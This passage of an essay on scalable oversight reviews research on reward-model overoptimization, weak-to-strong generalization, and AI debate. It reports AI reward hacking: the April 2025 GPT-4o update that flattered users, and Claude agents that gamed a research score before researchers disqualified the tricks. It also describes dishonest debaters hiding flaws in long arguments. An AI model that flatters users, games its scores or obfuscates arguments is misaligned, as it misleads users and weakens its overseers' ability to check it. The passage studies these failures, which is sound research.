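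The trend persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels. This agrees with the earlier calculation for the diamond agent, in which random mistakes weakened the push in the right direction without reversing it. Aouad and colleagues did not test systematic mistakes or human preferences.

Some methods train the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimize, and that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits them well.

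A more natural remedy is to collect new judgments as the system changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what this might achieve. If a developer divides the same total movement d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The new reward models therefore add βd log k to the score over k rounds. Going from one round to four adds about 1.39βd, but a second gain of that size requires sixteen rounds in total. The formula must fail at some point, or enough rounds would raise the score without limit.

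*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations of repeated retraining, again with a "gold" reward model in place of people. Overoptimization shrank from round to round as the proxy reward models came to match the gold model more closely. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was the most reliable approach, though it left less room to optimize the model.

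### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic. It not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

Developers had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

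Adding a useful reward can change which of two replies scores higher if the reward is given enough weight. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 on the main reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 10 percent of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.95 to 0.81. If it makes up 40 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.84 to 0.80.

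The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

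OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, says the model became sycophantic because the company focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply when they read it, so it can't reflect whether they regret following the advice a month later.

This is good evidence that feedback in a widely used product can favor the wrong behavior. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The feedback also came from users, who want something from the conversation, rather than from people paid to judge it. Chandna and colleagues think that because of this difference, results from one kind of feedback may not apply to the other.

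### Too little time, or no concept

Raters may fail because they lack time or skill, or because they lack the concept that separates good behavior from bad. Both failures look the same in a table of error rates, but only the second tests the gradualist reply.

A program that checks passwords might compare each guess with the real password one character at a time and stop at the first mismatch. It would then take slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly, so an attacker could work out the password character by character by measuring these delays. A hurried rater who knows about such attacks might overlook the flaw, but would probably find it with another hour. A rater who has never thought of a delay as something that could reveal a secret might study the program for a week, run a thousand tests, see it correctly accept or reject every password, and approve it.

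More time should therefore reduce the first rater's errors but have little effect on the second's. The second rater needs someone to explain the attack, which might take a minute.

Wen and colleagues' results fit a lack of time much better than a missing concept. Other people had found the right answers to the raters' questions simply by working without a time limit. The raters knew what it meant for an author to make a claim or for a program to fail a test, and the experiment gives no reason to think that they lacked a concept. It does not show how much of the problem was time and how much was skill, because Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare raters of different ability.

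Fake citations are another problem that people know how to detect, because a rater can look up a reference and see whether it exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* describes this check as the expensive step that developers skip when they collect preferences.

Missing concepts don't explain the GPT-4o episode either. People know what flattery is, and OpenAI's testers had discussed its risk for some time. Many users may have recognized the flattery and enjoyed it. More time to press the button might have made little difference to their ratings, though they might have rated the same answers very differently if asked a month later.

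The reward-model experiments come a little closer. A proxy with 3 million weights probably cannot represent everything that a gold model with 6 billion uses to judge an answer, so the system's feedback may have come from a model that lacked the relevant concepts. The improvement with size would fit this explanation. But Gao and colleagues did not examine which concepts the small models lacked, and a small network may also fail because it applies the right concepts badly. The labels also came from the larger model, whereas labels from people who lack a concept would lack it too.

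An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could choose a flaw like the one in the password checker, recruit programmers who had never heard of it, and give some of them ten minutes and others several days. If the extra time did not help, the researchers could explain the flaw and see whether the ratings improved. They could then train models on the ratings from before and after the explanation. None of the experiments above did this.

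### What new ratings can restore

A defender of the gradualist reply can fairly answer that developers can collect new ratings when the system changes, give raters more information and time, or give them help from AI. In the rerun of the passage task, the model learned almost nothing without the missing text but was right 72 percent of the time with it. New reward models reduced overoptimization in the simulations. OpenAI's staff recognized the problem with GPT-4o within days of its release, and the company promised to test for sycophancy in future.

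In each case, though, the correct judgment was already available. The passage contained the answer, the gold model could score any new output, and OpenAI's staff could recognize sycophancy. Developers only had to add that judgment to the feedback.

One can divide the total error of a reward model into two parts. If V is the true value of an output, H is the raters' judgment of it and P is the reward model's score, then

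P − V = (P − H) + (H − V).

New ratings and larger reward models reduce P − H, the difference between the reward model and the raters. Gao and colleagues measured only this difference, since the gold score stood in for both H and V. They acknowledged that raters may choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and gave the robot hand as an example. Reducing H − V requires better judgments from the raters.

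Suppose the people rating the password checker don't know that a program's delays can reveal information about a password, so they give 1 to any program that accepts and rejects the right passwords. A safe program and the one with the revealing delays both score 1, and if the flawed one runs slightly faster, they may give it 1.1. Collecting another 100,000 ratings from the same people would give the developer a more precise estimate of their preference for the flawed program.

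If somebody explains the attack, the next set of ratings can correct the mistake, and the system's values can start to catch up. This is the strongest form of the gradualist reply, in which the raters' concepts develop alongside the system's. It works for the password checker because security researchers already understand the flaw. If the system alone understood it, the raters would not know what to ask about.

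## Weak models supervising stronger ones

People may not need to judge everything a system does. If it learned good values from behavior they could judge, it might also behave well where they can't. This is hard to test directly, because nobody can tell whether a system is right when it knows more than everyone else. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested it indirectly, using a small language model in place of the human raters and a larger one in place of the system that knows more than they do. The small model was often wrong, but the researchers had the correct answers and could check the larger model against them.

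### A small model in place of a person

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI first trained the small model, the supervisor, on questions with correct answers. The supervisor then labeled new questions, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. This copy's accuracy served as a ceiling because it indicated how well the large model could do without wrong labels.

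They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 percent of the questions right, the student 72 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent. The student has gained 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 12/20, or 60 percent. A student that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that lost nothing from the wrong labels would have a PGR of 100 percent. If the student does worse than its supervisor, the PGR is negative.

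The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The table gives the results for three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as science and ethics | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
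| Chess puzzles, where the model predicts the best first move | Near 0 for the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies, which added 10 to 20 points |

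These models are now old, and the figures are weak evidence of what the best current models would achieve. The differences between tasks are still informative. Reward modeling, the task closest to learning values, had the worst results. The "correct" answers in that task were also just the preferences of human raters, so even a PGR of 100 percent would have reproduced the raters' mistakes. Burns and colleagues did not train a system on the resulting reward models. Gao and colleagues found that a reward model that does well on existing answers can still fail once a system optimizes against it.

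In what the researchers call bootstrapping, the smallest model labels questions for a slightly larger one, which labels questions for the next, and so on up to the largest. This resembles the small steps in the gradualist reply. Bootstrapping helped a lot in chess, where students learned well from supervisors close to their own size, but it made little difference on the language questions and none in reward modeling.

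Training can also make a student worse and still produce a positive PGR, because PGR compares the student with its supervisor, not with the student before training. If the student in the example could already answer 75 percent of the questions, training lowered its accuracy to 72 percent but still produced a PGR of 60 percent. Similarly, in chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. Testing whether feedback improves or erodes a system's values would therefore also require comparing the system with itself before the feedback.

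### Why a student can beat its teacher

A large pre-trained model has often learned the relevant concept before anyone labels examples of it, so the labels only have to identify that concept. Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as favorable or unfavorable but misreads sarcasm. The student model can already tell whether a reviewer liked the film, and this distinction matches most of the labels. Training therefore connects the student's answers to that distinction, which also gives the right answer for sarcastic reviews.

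The supervisor's mistakes also have to be hard to learn. Suppose it labels 100 questions and gets a random 40 wrong. A student that always gives the true answer matches 60 of the labels. Unless the student memorizes individual questions, it can't find a rule that matches more, so it does best by learning to answer correctly. When Burns and colleagues replaced a weak model's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

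Real supervisors' mistakes were not random, but larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students did. This was surprising, because a larger network has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. The result favors the gradualist reply, since it suggests that more capable systems do not automatically absorb more of their raters' mistakes.

Training on flawed labels from a weak supervisor also made the right concept easier to find inside the student, even though the student's own answers did not make full use of it. The researchers trained a linear probe, like the ones used on the "quirky" models, to read the correct answers from the last layer of a large model. The probe was right 72 percent of the time on average. After they trained the large model on the supervisor's labels, a new probe was right 78 percent of the time, close to the 82 percent the model reached when they trained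 all of it on correct answers. However, the researchers needed correct answers to train the probe.

The reward for confidence, which worked so well on the language questions, changes the target that the student learns from. For each question, the target becomes

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer,

where the student's answer is rounded to 0 or 1 and α sets how much it counts. Suppose the supervisor puts the probability of "yes" at 0.3 and the student leans toward "yes." Ordinary training would pull the student down to 0.3. With α at 0.75, the highest value the researchers used, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep its opinion.

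This helps when the student is right and the supervisor is wrong, but it also preserves the student's existing answers when they are wrong, much as the diamond agent would have defended a mistaken value. The rounding also relied on knowing that about half the answers should be "yes," which was true only because the researchers had balanced the questions. When the research group EleutherAI repeated the work on other models, a version of this method was the only one it tried that showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

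### Mistakes that a student can learn

Now suppose the 40 wrong labels are on the 40 longest questions. A student that gives the true answer to short questions and the wrong answer to long ones matches all 100 labels, so training will favor that student, as it favored the diamond agent that had learned about gold rings.

Burns and colleagues tried this too, by reversing the labels on the longest questions. The student learned these mistakes much faster than it learned a weak model's ordinary mistakes. In another test, they made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's label to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. With the reward for confidence, the PGR was less than 5 percent, compared with about 80 percent on the original questions.

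Even with ordinary labels, students copied more of the labels' mistakes as training went on. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points to the PGR in reward modeling and about 15 on the language questions, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers. When people supervise a system that knows more than they do, continued training might therefore undo some of its early gains, and they would not be able to tell from their own labels.

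Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out exactly what a student inherits in a simple case, where the student is a linear model and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. They split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, I, and a part it can't, F. The student inherits I and filters out F. It also has an error of its own, A, if it can't represent the whole truth. So

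supervisor's error = I + F

student's error = I + A,

and the student beats its supervisor only if F is larger than A. Suppose two supervisors each have an error of 5, and the student can represent the whole truth, so A is 0. If the student can represent 1 unit of one supervisor's error and 4 units of the other's, its own error will be 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, although the supervisors are equally accurate.

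A system with a richer ontology can represent more of the truth, which reduces A. It may also be able to represent more of its supervisor's mistakes, which moves error from F to I. For example, a network that can model how people perceive depth in a flat picture can learn when they will mistake a fake grasp for a real one.

Li and Cai also show that it can be impossible to tell from the labels alone whether training on them will help. In their example, each case has three features, u, z and v, each randomly +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisor labels each case 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The truth could be u/2 + v or the exact opposite, and the labels would be the same either way.

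| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Effect of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | The student is worse by 1 |
| −(u/2 + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 | The student is better by 3 |

The cases, the labels and the student are identical in both rows, so more labels from the same supervisor cannot show which row applies. A fairly small number of correct labels can settle the question, so the problem is manageable for a company that can pay experts to check a sample. The problem is much more serious if the supervisor is mistaken because it lacks a concept that everyone else lacks too, since nobody can then supply the correct labels. The proofs do not cover fully retraining a language model, which also changes the student's features.

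### A supervisor on unfamiliar ground

In the OpenAI experiments, the supervisor labeled the same kind of questions it had learned from. But people who supervise a more capable system may have to judge situations unlike any they know. For example, a radiologist used to one scanner may misread images from another.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested this with photographs. They trained a supervisor on ordinary pictures, then had it label pictures degraded in 19 different ways and trained a stronger student on the labels. The degradation made the labels unreliable in new ways, and for 11 of the 19 types, the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor despite its greater ability.

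Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors that start from different random weights. The student first learns from the pictures on which all the supervisors agree. Training then adjusts how much each supervisor counts as the student keeps learning. The student usually came to rely most on the most accurate supervisor, though nobody had identified that supervisor beforehand.

RAVEN was also tested on preferences. The supervisors learned from comparisons of how helpful replies were, then judged which replies were less harmful. This is closer to the worry about values, because the supervisors were applying what they had learned about one value to another. On the preference tests, RAVEN did 33 percent better than the best alternative tested.

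RAVEN needs supervisors that make different mistakes. If none of the orchard's raters has heard of the fungus, they will all agree that the glossy fruit is better, and the student will learn from those cases first. Li and Cai prove a general version of this for their linear students. Disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ, but not the error they share.

Another theoretical result concerns students that already have the right concept. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, describe a model's answers as a mixture of several hidden concepts, or ways of answering:

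p(y | x) = Σ p(k | x) × p(y | x, k), summing over the concepts k.

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and p(k | x) is how often the model uses concept k. The assumption that alignment only has to change these frequencies favors the gradualist reply, because the model doesn't have to learn what good behavior is.

Two common methods do not converge on the right mixture of concepts, however much data they have. Training directly on the supervisor's labels combines the original model's biases with the supervisor's mistakes, and the two do not generally cancel out. The other method, label refinement, shows the strong model some questions with the supervisor's answers and prompts it for better answers. The model has to infer from these examples which concept people want. If they want concept A but the supervisor's mistakes lead the model to infer B one time in five, the refined labels will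 follow A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and producing more labels in the same way will not change those proportions.

Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealized procedure that reaches the right mixture by working backward from the distorted answers, but they do not expect it to be practical. Their proof depends on their assumptions about how models work, and other theorists have proved that direct training succeeds under different assumptions. In Somerstep and colleagues' test on mathematical reasoning, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned nothing useful from weaker models' answers.

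### Stopping where people can judge

So far, the supervisor has labeled everything, including the questions it gets wrong. The gradualist can make the more sensible proposal that raters score only the behavior they understand. Someone who learned as a child to admit breaking a plate does not need a separate lesson about every kind of fraud they could commit as a banker. If a system's values generalize in this way, feedback can stop when people can no longer judge the behavior, and none of that feedback needs to be reversed.

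This is probably the gradualist's best reply. Researchers can test it by training a model on correct answers to easy questions and then giving it hard ones. They call success on the hard questions "easy-to-hard generalization." Burns and colleagues ran this test on chess puzzles with Elo ratings, which measure difficulty by how often people of different strengths solve each puzzle. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1,200 would solve a puzzle rated 2,000 about once in a hundred attempts.

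Models trained only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which varied between 800 and 1,300, often improved on harder puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

Chess is an unfavorable test of the gradualist's reply, however, because a model may fail a hard puzzle when it can't calculate far enough ahead, and better values would not fix that. The reply assumes a system that can already behave well in the hard cases and needs only to apply what it has learned to value.

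The language questions come closer, because large models could already answer many of them. The researchers rated a question's difficulty by how large a model had to be to answer it reliably. Training on harder questions generally gave better results, but large models often did well after training on easy ones alone. Generalization looked even better when GPT-4 judged which questions were easy, but that result is less convincing. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, and smaller models may find the long ones easier when the extra text gives them more context. The probes on the "quirky" models had also carried over fairly well from easy questions to hard ones.

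### How easy cases can teach a hard concept

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) explains mathematically how a student could learn to use something its supervisor can't represent. The data contain easy signals, hard signals and noise. The supervisor is so simple that it can use only the easy signals, so it is right exactly half the time on examples that have only hard ones. The student is a slightly more complex network that could learn both.

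Suppose a supervisor labels 100 pictures of dogs and cats, in which faces are an easier signal than tails. Forty pictures show only a face, 40 show a face and a tail, and 20 show only a tail. The supervisor labels the 80 pictures with faces correctly and guesses on the other 20, getting 10 right. A student that went by the tail would match the supervisor's label in 50 of the 60 pictures that show one. The student can therefore learn that tails matter, and then correctly classify the pictures on which its supervisor guessed.

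The pictures that show both signals are essential. Without them, going by the tail would match 10 of the 20 labels, no better than chance, and the student would learn nothing about tails from the feedback. If the supervisor had a systematic bias instead of guessing, the student could even learn to read tails backward. For example, if only 10 pictures showed both signals and the supervisor mislabeled all 20 that showed only a tail, going by the tail would match only 10 of the 30 labels.

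Oh and colleagues prove that gradient descent can teach the student both signals if enough examples contain both. When data are scarce, the student fits the supervisor's wrong labels along with the right ones. It still classifies new cases almost perfectly if it has enough examples, but with too few, fitting the wrong labels makes it less accurate. When data are plentiful, the student corrects the supervisor's mistakes early in training. But in their experiments, training it until it matched every label raised its error back to about the supervisor's level.

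This is the clearest support in this line of research for the claim that feedback can tie a system's behavior to a concept its raters lack. In the orchard, a treatment that kills the fungus and also spoils this season's fruit is the equivalent of a picture with both a face and a tail. The raters give it a low score because of the fruit, and training can then connect that score to the fungus. If enough such treatments occur, the system may also learn to avoid treatments whose damage will take ten years to show.

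But Oh and colleagues' data contain only true signals and noise. Real feedback can also support a concept that fits all the easy cases and gives the wrong answer in the hard ones. When damage to the fungus spoils the fruit within a season, a system that values healthy trees gets the same scores as one that values good photographs of fruit. The two systems behave differently only when the damage is slow, and the raters have agreed not to score those cases.

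Stopping the feedback is still better than rewarding the glossier fruit, because it removes the pressure toward the wrong value. Whether the system ends up with the right value then depends on which of the two its network learns more readily. An honest child may generalize well because human minds, families and schools all favor certain ways of extending a rule. The experiments on easy and hard questions show that, on subjects people know well, language models often extend rules as people intend. They do not show how a model would extend a rule about something like the fungus.

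### Deciding which labels to use

Raters would also need to know which cases they can't judge reliably. The programmer who had never considered that timing could leak a password would have thought the password checker was easy to judge, tested it thoroughly and approved it with confidence.

Burns and colleagues tried using only the 5 to 20 percent of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the supervisor was right about 60 percent of the time, but not once its accuracy reached 70 to 80 percent. The method may have failed at the higher accuracy because it discarded so many useful examples. Unreliable confidence doesn't explain the failure, since the supervisor's confidence was usually a fair guide to its accuracy.

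In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a strong model to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate was above 0.8, they trained the model on its own answer. Otherwise they used the weak supervisor's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

With GPT-2 as the supervisor and a much larger model as the student, this raised the PGR from 46 to 65 percent on science questions and from 21 to 35 percent on questions about everyday situations. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it rose only from 4 to 15 percent. Rewarding confidence gave a PGR of about −11 percent on the reading questions, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor. Choosing when to trust the student therefore seems safer than always rewarding its confidence.

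However, Lang, Huang and Li needed questions from other subjects with known correct answers to teach the model to recognize what it knows. They report that this ability carries over to new subjects and harder questions. It may carry over less well to values, because a model can be sure it knows what people want in a situation people have never thought about, and there is no answer key for such situations from which it could have learned that it was overconfident.

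### Searching for better methods with AI

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could improve on these methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a model with 4 billion weights on labels from one with half a billion. The labels were judgments of which chatbot reply was better, similar to those in the reward-modeling task where OpenAI's results had been poor. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a PGR of 23 percent. The agents reached 97 percent in another five days and cost about $18,000.

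Most of the successful methods compare the supervisor's labels with patterns inside the student. One looks for a direction inside the student along which opposite answers get opposite scores, and gives more weight to labels that agree with it. Another estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each question, and corrects the labels before training on them. This loosely resembles Lang and Forré's proposal to model what a rater believes.

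The 97 percent is weaker evidence about supervision than it looks. The agents could not see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn the PGR, which the researchers calculated from those answers. So although the student was trained on a weak supervisor's labels, the agents that designed the training had reliable feedback on whether it was working. People who supervise a system on questions they can't answer could not calculate this score.

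Finding a method on questions with known answers is still useful if the method then works elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 94 percent on mathematics and 47 percent on programming. The programming figure is relevant to the gradualist's best reply because the training problems were easy to medium, while the test also included much harder ones. The second-best method reached 75 percent on mathematics but made performance worse on programming. It relied heavily on the student's abilities before training, which were much weaker in programming.

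Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they had not found a good way to draw out the model's own preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct the labels. They tested only one method, so the result doesn't rule out success at this scale. But it suggests that the agents had partly fitted their methods to the models and data they were working with.

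The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In a math task, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, and told the student to choose that answer regardless of the supervisor. In a coding task, one ran the programs against tests to see which were correct. The researchers understood these tricks and disqualified them, but Anthropic warns that people may find such work harder to check as the agents' ideas become stranger.

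### Human mistakes and human knowledge

OpenAI emphasized, when announcing the original results in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that the large model had answered correctly even on hard problems where the small one failed. Burns and colleagues explained why supervising the large model this way might be easier than supervising a system that knows more than any person.

One reason is that their students had little practice at imitating small language models. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from human writing, so they may find it easy to reproduce human mistakes, like the human simulator in the vault. The test with the supervisor's opinion added to each question suggests what could happen, since the student gained almost nothing. That test is an extreme case because the student could read the opinion directly. A system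 that has to work out a rater's opinion may still find the truth easier to use.

The other reason is that people had already written about most of the tested skills. The student's training text probably contained many science questions with good answers, so it had learned how to answer correctly before it was trained on the weak labels. Knowledge that a system developed on its own and that no person ever wrote down may be harder to bring out.

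The researchers partly addressed this with a test on images. The student was a vision model that had learned from pictures without labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, a much older image classifier. AlexNet was right 56.6 percent of the time, the student 64.2 percent and the ceiling 74.9 percent, which gives a PGR of about 42 percent. With another student, the PGR was 58 percent. So a student can beat its supervisor without having seen examples of the task. But people had still chosen and named the categories.

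Burns and colleagues say their hopes for the method also depend on a future model having a concept, such as honesty, that extends to new situations in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the model did. The concept would also have to be natural enough to the model for weak labels to pick it out. The gradualist reply depends on much the same assumption, which held in these experiments because the researchers chose tasks on which people already agreed about the right answers.

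They suggested making the test more realistic by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models. A child's mistakes would resemble an adult's more than a small model's do, and adults could still check the results. Nobody could check them on a question that no adult can answer, because calculating a PGR requires the correct answers. If the student disagreed with its supervisors on such a question, the supervisors would have to decide whether they had missed something or the student was wrong.

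## Judges helped by debate and AI critique

The supervisors in the weak-to-strong experiments worked alone, and they might have made fewer mistakes with help from AI systems as capable as the one they were judging. Finding ways to provide such help is a large part of scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as research on protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In some of these protocols a model critiques its own work, and in others two models debate in front of a judge.

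Debate and AI critique both rely on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Likewise, a judge with the right help might score work they could never have done themselves. Sam Bowman, who described research on debate at Anthropic in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, hopes that whenever people rely on a system's answer, the reasons for it will come down to something they fully understand.

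### Is judging easier than doing?

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, used this asymmetry to support something close to the gradualist reply. He was arguing against Nate Soares's view, in *A central AI alignment problem*, that a system's capabilities will generalize better than its alignment. Millidge thinks the opposite is more likely because judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Verifying a proof is generally easier than finding one, and young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Language models also learn a lot about human values from their training text, since people love to discuss them, and a reward model is often just a small addition to a large network that has already learned this.

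A reward model of this kind might represent the orchard's fungus even if no rater had heard of it, but the model would still learn from the raters to reward the glossier fruit.

Millidge also points out that a judge who is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad, and will usually do fine. This is sensible advice for a judge who knows they are unsure, but it would not have helped the programmer who had never heard of timing attacks, because they were confident that the password checker was safe.

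A proof is easy to check because its writer and reader share a language and a set of rules. Someone who has never learned to multiply can't confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051. Checking is therefore easy only for a judge who already has the concepts it requires. Millidge partly anticipates this. He warns that a system optimizing directly against a reward model may find the reward model's weaknesses if that model can represent much less than the system can, which he says is typical today.

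*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* raises a different objection. A system may fully understand what its supervisors want and still not act on it, and Millidge's evidence is mostly about understanding.

### How a debate works

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. In a typical version, a model called Alice answers a question and a second model, Bob, argues that her answer is wrong. They may reply to each other for several rounds before a weaker judge decides who won. If the judge gives Alice a score of r, Bob gets 1 − r. Training adjusts both models to win more often. Alice and Bob are often the same network with different instructions, so Bob can probably detect any weakness in her answer that she can.

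*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice goes through the function line by line to show that it doesn't. Bob objects to a single line, which uses a library of existing code, and they then disagree about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

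Narrowing a dispute this way can be very efficient. If an argument has a million steps and Bob can always tell which half contains the mistake, he needs only 20 rounds to find the faulty step, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

A debate could help a judge who lacks a concept by replacing a claim they can't assess with several they can. Suppose Alice recommends the treatment that makes the orchard's fruit glossier, and Bob says it will kill the trees within ten years because it kills the fungus. Bob can direct the raters to an orchard treated twelve years ago and a similar, untreated one next door. They can then score the treatment by counting the dead trees in each.

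This requires evidence the raters can understand. If the treatment is new, no orchard has dead trees to count yet, so Bob would have to argue from soil measurements and root chemistry. Each step of that argument might require another concept the raters lack.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate could let a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking settle problems much too large to check directly. They assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters do not, and may be unable to find a mistake they know exists.

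### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, using physics questions among others. They found ways to prevent several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. They addressed this by saving a copy of the debater at the time of the statement, so the opponent could ask the copy what it had meant.

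Researchers studying debate could not fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that it has no such factors. She divides the possible factors into a lower and a higher range and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims must be false, but he can't tell which. Whichever he challenges, Alice divides that range again. If the judge eventually checks one tiny range, they will almost certainly find no factor and conclude that Alice was right.

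Alice can make the same complaint about an honest argument. When Bob presents a long proof that the fast test works, she can say that it must contain a mistake, though she doesn't know where. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument and an opponent who insists that it is wrong, but can't see an error.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than running the test. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to distinguish from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long, and an error in one step can undermine them. Two that Barnes and Christiano published had about 30 steps each when less than half written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a step. If each of 30 necessary steps has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the argument has about a 74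 percent chance of being right (0.99³⁰). With 100 steps, the chance falls to 37 percent.

Concepts make this problem worse. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts are often right to be 90 percent confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check. The expert's concepts keep the reasoning short, and the expert may trust them because of long experience rather than any argument. A doctor who has seen hundreds of rashes may recognize one at a glance but struggle to prove the diagnosis to someone who has seen none. Similarly, a system might reach an answer quickly using its own concepts, but putting the reasoning in human terms might make it so long that the system could no longer find mistakes in it.

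If a judge can't tell these arguments apart, honest and dishonest debaters will earn the same score on average. If the judge is more impressed by a detailed argument than by an opponent who says there must be a mistake somewhere, training will reward obfuscation.

### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with this. Alice, the prover, divides her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

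In the last round, Alice's reward is

a × (z − p),

where p is Bob's probability, z is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 if not, and a is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high." Earlier rounds use a similar formula, but z comes from Bob's own estimates for the next set of claims, so he loses if his estimates don't fit together.

Suppose Alice's answer is wrong. It depends on ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a probability of 0.9 but gives the whole answer a probability near 0, because the ten claims can't all be true. If Alice picks a claim at random and says "too low," then on average she earns

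0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.

Alice also earns nothing on average by saying "too high". But if she knows that all ten claims are true and Bob gives one of them only 0.5, she can pick that one and earn 0.5. Her earnings depend on what she knows, so on average she gains nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

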